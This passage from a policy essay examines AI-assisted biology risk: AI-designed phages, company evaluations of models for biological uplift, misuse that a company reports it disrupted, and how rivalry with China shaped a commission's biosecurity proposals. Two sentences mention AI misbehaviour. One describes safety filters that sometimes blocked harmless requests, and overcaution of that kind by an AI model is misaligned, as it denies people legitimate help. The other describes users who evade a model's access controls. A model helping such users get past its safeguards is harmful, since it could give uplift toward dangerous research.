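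The team synthesized nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working phages, according to CAS, a scientific information service. A mixture of them worked against bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. This is good news for treating antibiotic-resistant infections, but it also means AI-designed viruses got around a defense that had stopped natural ones.

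The experiment does not show that Evo 2 could design a virus dangerous to humans. Phages don't infect people, the models worked from a template, and Evo 2's developers had left many viral sequences out of its training data.

Whether the phages meet the National Academies' example of a trigger depends on how "predictably" is interpreted. About one design in 20 worked, which is not very predictable, but a laboratory that can make 300 candidates needs only one that works. The committee's example would require only a risk assessment, and the phage result is close enough to justify one.

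### How AI companies rate their own models

AI companies began to act on biological risk soon after the final report came out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a "precautionary decision", made because the model had done better on its tests.

Anthropic has since become more worried. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the biology skills of its most capable class of models posed "a substantial risk of uplift", meaning they could make a malicious user more capable. It set the filters so cautiously that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training make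 and use known chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's assessments now focus on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026, could do neither. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the assessment, reports that the model tended to overcomplicate plans and was worse than an expert at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones.

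OpenAI is also testing for expert skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which a model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, the model planned and carried out changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the trials. A company may treat its model as dangerous only because it can't rule the danger out, and it has commercial reasons both to play down a risk and to advertise a powerful product. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests and to arrange independent risk assessments. The government could have done some of this independent assessment if it had adopted the commission staff's 2024 idea of a group at NIST to evaluate AI models.

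### Suspicious users of an American model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that five of the cases involved work that could have supported biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function experiments on dangerous viruses.

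Anthropic concluded that significant dual-use research was associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", but it did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described the users as "working scientists" and did not say they intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company did not name the researchers or their institutions, so outsiders cannot check the connection to any government.

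The cases support part of the commissioners' argument, because Anthropic connected the work to rival states. But the tool was American, so controls on exporting laboratory equipment or investing in Chinese companies would not have prevented the work. The users were not even working with Anthropic's most capable models. If the commissioners were right to worry about foreign governments, that was a reason to pay more attention to American AI models.

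### The risk in late 2026

National security experts are now fairly worried that AI will help someone develop a bioweapon. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 of them. Bettelheim and Owens reported that 70 percent thought AI meaningfully increased this risk, or would within two to three years. The experts saw the main threat as AI helping less skilled people and states. The 70 percent includes both experts who thought the risk had already risen and those who only expected it to, and it measures opinion rather than the risk itself.

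No public trial has shown that AI enables a beginner to make a dangerous pathogen, and no published experiment has produced an AI-designed virus that infects people. Even so, the reasons for reassurance in early 2025 have weakened. Chatbots now give better advice than the bad advice they gave then, and AI has designed simple, working viruses. The main protection is still the need for laboratory skill and equipment.

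Federal rules have not extended to AI models, despite evidence that the models pose risks. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Congress had not created broad authority to regulate AI, in general or in biology. The new DNA screening policy imposes duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks.

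### The case that competition sharpened concern

Sam Weiss Evans made part of this case himself in June 2026, writing for the Federation of American Scientists. He stressed that the commission had "concluded unanimously" that the country's biosecurity problem was structural and needed a dedicated institution. S. 3741, the Senate's DNA screening bill, would order a study that he described as the first legislative step toward creating such an institution.

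Evans also used competition to argue for such an agency, writing that it would have quickly identified and countered the threat that low-cost Chinese DNA makers posed to intellectual property. He used to lead the commission's biosecurity work and has a stake in its proposal, but he is right that commissioners from both parties supported it.

He does not say that rivalry with China produced this support. That is an inference, and it depends partly on the premise that Congress listens more readily to warnings about safety when they come with warnings about a rival. The commission's mandate barely covered misuse, yet the commissioners proposed a billion-dollar safety office to Congress in the same document as their plan to beat China.

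The other premise is that a country needs good safety rules to stay ahead. NSCEB argues that fixing the government's outdated approach would "secure America's technological lead" by giving companies and universities more confidence. The commissioners also wanted the United States to be home to the most innovative work on biosafety and biosecurity, as well as the most innovative products. Someone who accepts this reasoning has a motive to pay for safety even if they care only about winning.

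The main objection is that Congress can adopt the competition measures without creating the safety office, as it has done so far. If rivalry with China made safety much more attractive, the office should have benefited. Defenders could reply that Congress rarely creates new regulators, and that without the China argument the proposal might never have reached lawmakers with bipartisan support.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Rivalry probably helped get the proposal considered, but that is much less than getting it enacted. The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than Evans suggests, because the commissioners approved the safety office as part of a package.

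### The case that competition softened concern

BioCentury came closest to arguing that competition softened concern about catastrophe. Its article said that the commissioners portrayed China as "a malevolent force" and so paired help for American industry with efforts to slow China down. But the article's concern was lost cooperation, and it did not claim that the commissioners had neglected pandemics. The rest of the argument is an inference from what the final report says and omits.

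Most of the dangers in NSCEB's report come from China or an unnamed enemy. The executive summary includes a question about what would happen "if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against us", but no matching question about a leak from an American laboratory or a small group that gets help from an American AI model. Staying ahead offers little protection against an accident at home, but a reader could easily conclude from the report that it would keep the country safe.

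The report's language also makes caution look like a disadvantage. "The choice is stark," the commissioners write: "do nothing and accept defeat, or act swiftly." This leaves out the option of acting swiftly on most things and slowly on a few dangerous ones. They complain that the current system puts an "undue burden on researchers and innovators" and treat sudden pauses as harmful, though they want steady oversight to prevent such pauses.

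The final report also placed no duties on AI developers, although outside experts had asked for mandatory testing. That omission matters only if AI models add to the danger, which looks considerably more likely now than it did then.

That timing is the best defense of the commissioners. The National Academies and the Johns Hopkins center had both described limited risks, and the commissioners can't fairly be blamed for not foreseeing the trials and experiments of 2026. But the same experts had recommended preparing for models that did not yet exist. The commissioners were willing to spend billions of dollars on a biotechnology breakthrough they could neither define nor date, and they could have shown the same foresight about the dangers for much less money.

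It is harder to show that competition caused the commissioners to leave AI developers out of their recommendations. They had said they would cover only biotechnology, they needed a text that everyone could accept, and the new president had just revoked the previous administration's order on AI. Any of these might have been enough to explain the omission. The commissioners treated promising forecasts differently from worrying ones, which is suggestive but would fit several of these explanations.

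A later White House policy shows more clearly how a focus on rivals can shape a safety rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer-based work. It prohibits the computer-based work itself, including software that could help design new agents, only if the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. A modeling project that is acceptable at an American university could therefore be prohibited if it had a Chinese partner.

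A sensible reason to be stricter with a rival is that American officials cannot inspect its laboratories. But if an American university posts its finished model online, anyone can download it, including people in China. The commission did not write this policy.

### Groups that started from other concerns

If AI models dropped out of the final report because of the competition argument, groups whose work began with biological threats should have paid more attention to AI models, and groups whose work began with China should have paid less. The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second.

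The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded body of former senior policymakers, founded in 2014. It keeps a list of technologies that the country should develop against biological threats. It added AI as the sixteenth after a public meeting in June 2026 called "Pandora's Prompt", according to the commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). It wants the government to invest in evaluating AI models and making them safer, and in AI for detecting outbreaks, developing medicines and tracing attacks to their source. The summary of its brief does not mention China.

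This commission also says chatbots can now provide "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. This claim goes somewhat further than the public laboratory evidence, although it fits the results on computer-based tasks.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues started from deterrence in their August 2026 study for Harvard's Belfer Center. A government usually deters an attack by threatening punishment or by making the attack hard to carry out. They would add resilience, so that an attacker expects the country to detect an outbreak, identify who caused it and recover quickly. They say the threat is spreading beyond state programs to "new actors", and they devote nearly 20 pages to the biological risks of general-purpose AI models. An appendix considers whether developers should be legally liable for those risks. They also care about innovation, which they include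 in the study's subtitle.

Another Belfer Center paper, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, is a better test because it shares the commissioners' starting point. It states that competition with China makes American dominance "essential" and that the country can't sacrifice its advantage "in the name of caution". Yet it recommends that government-authorized auditors enforce biological safeguards in the most advanced AI models. It would also require screening of all DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, including private ones.

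The paper treats the race as a reason to regulate. Companies' voluntary safeguards are "vulnerable to competitive pressure", because a company that spends time on testing may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that applies to every company removes much of that disadvantage. The commissioners could have made this argument without retracting anything they had said about China.

| Source | Starting point | Main danger | Treatment of AI models |
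|---|---|---|---|
| NSCEB | Competition with China | Adversaries, especially China | No duties for developers |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Biological threats | AI that makes threats easier to create | Investment in evaluation and safeguards |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | Deterrence and resilience | States and a growing range of other actors | Recommendations on both general-purpose models and biological tools |
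| Belfer Center | Competition with China and catastrophic risk | Easier misuse now, AI-designed pathogens later | Safeguards enforced by licensed auditors |

The comparison is imperfect. The biodefense commission and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues published more than a year after the final report and had better evidence. Even the biodefense commission, which exists to study biological threats, did not make AI a separate priority until 2026. None of the other three had to agree on a text with sitting legislators who would then have to defend it. These differences could explain some of the gap, but the Belfer Center paper shows that it is possible to believe in the race without ignoring American AI models.

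### How people received the final report

Supporters mostly repeated the message about China. John Crowley, who leads the trade group BIO, said that without bold action the country would "cede its dominance in biotech to China in the next few years", as quoted in Bio.News' *Congressional commission urges support in U.S.-China competition for biotech dominance*. Two days after the release, he told a summit on AI and biotechnology that national security also meant protecting public health and defending against threats. BIO's members stood to gain from much of the $15 billion.

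The statement of support from the Federation of American Scientists barely touched on danger. Yong-Bee Lim, who worked on global risk there, mentioned "reducing the risks of misuse", and his colleague Nazish Jeffery said people should keep refining and adding to the recommendations. Neither mentioned the tests of AI models that the organization had requested a year earlier.

At least one critic thought the commissioners had gone too far on security. In *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State*, published in the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2025) wrote that the commission was made up of "national security insiders" and was only "ostensibly" trying to strengthen American biotechnology. Given such suspicion, a larger safety office would have had opponents whatever argument the commissioners used for it.

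Vice chair Michelle Rozo kept to the same theme in June 2025, telling BIO's annual convention that the country "needs to remain in the lead in biotech", according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025).

Most of these people had an interest in the outcome, and they wrote their statements within days of the release, too soon for a careful review. The statements still show which part of a long document was easiest to repeat. The final report devoted several pages and a billion dollars to the safety office, but everyone emphasized China.

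### Whether talk of a race changes support for safety rules

There is little direct evidence on this question. The closest experiment is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used a conjoint design, in which people choose between imaginary policies that differ in several features, and their choices show which features matter to them.

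On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, whatever the AI was used for. They also preferred government regulation to private regulation, and international rules to national ones. People in China also leaned toward safety, but that preference was not statistically significant. General support for regulating AI was nevertheless highest in China, Britain and the United States.

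These results suggest that American politicians would not face much public resistance to safety rules for AI. The experiment did not test how voters respond when told that China is about to win. Its questions were also about AI in general, and public opinion does not directly determine what Congress puts in defense bills.

A better experiment would measure support among congressional staff and ordinary voters for universal DNA screening and for testing American AI models before release. It would randomly assign participants to first read a warning about China's progress in biotechnology, a passage about the risk of an engineered pandemic, or nothing. If the warning about China raised support for screening but lowered it for testing AI models, both sides of this dispute would be partly right.
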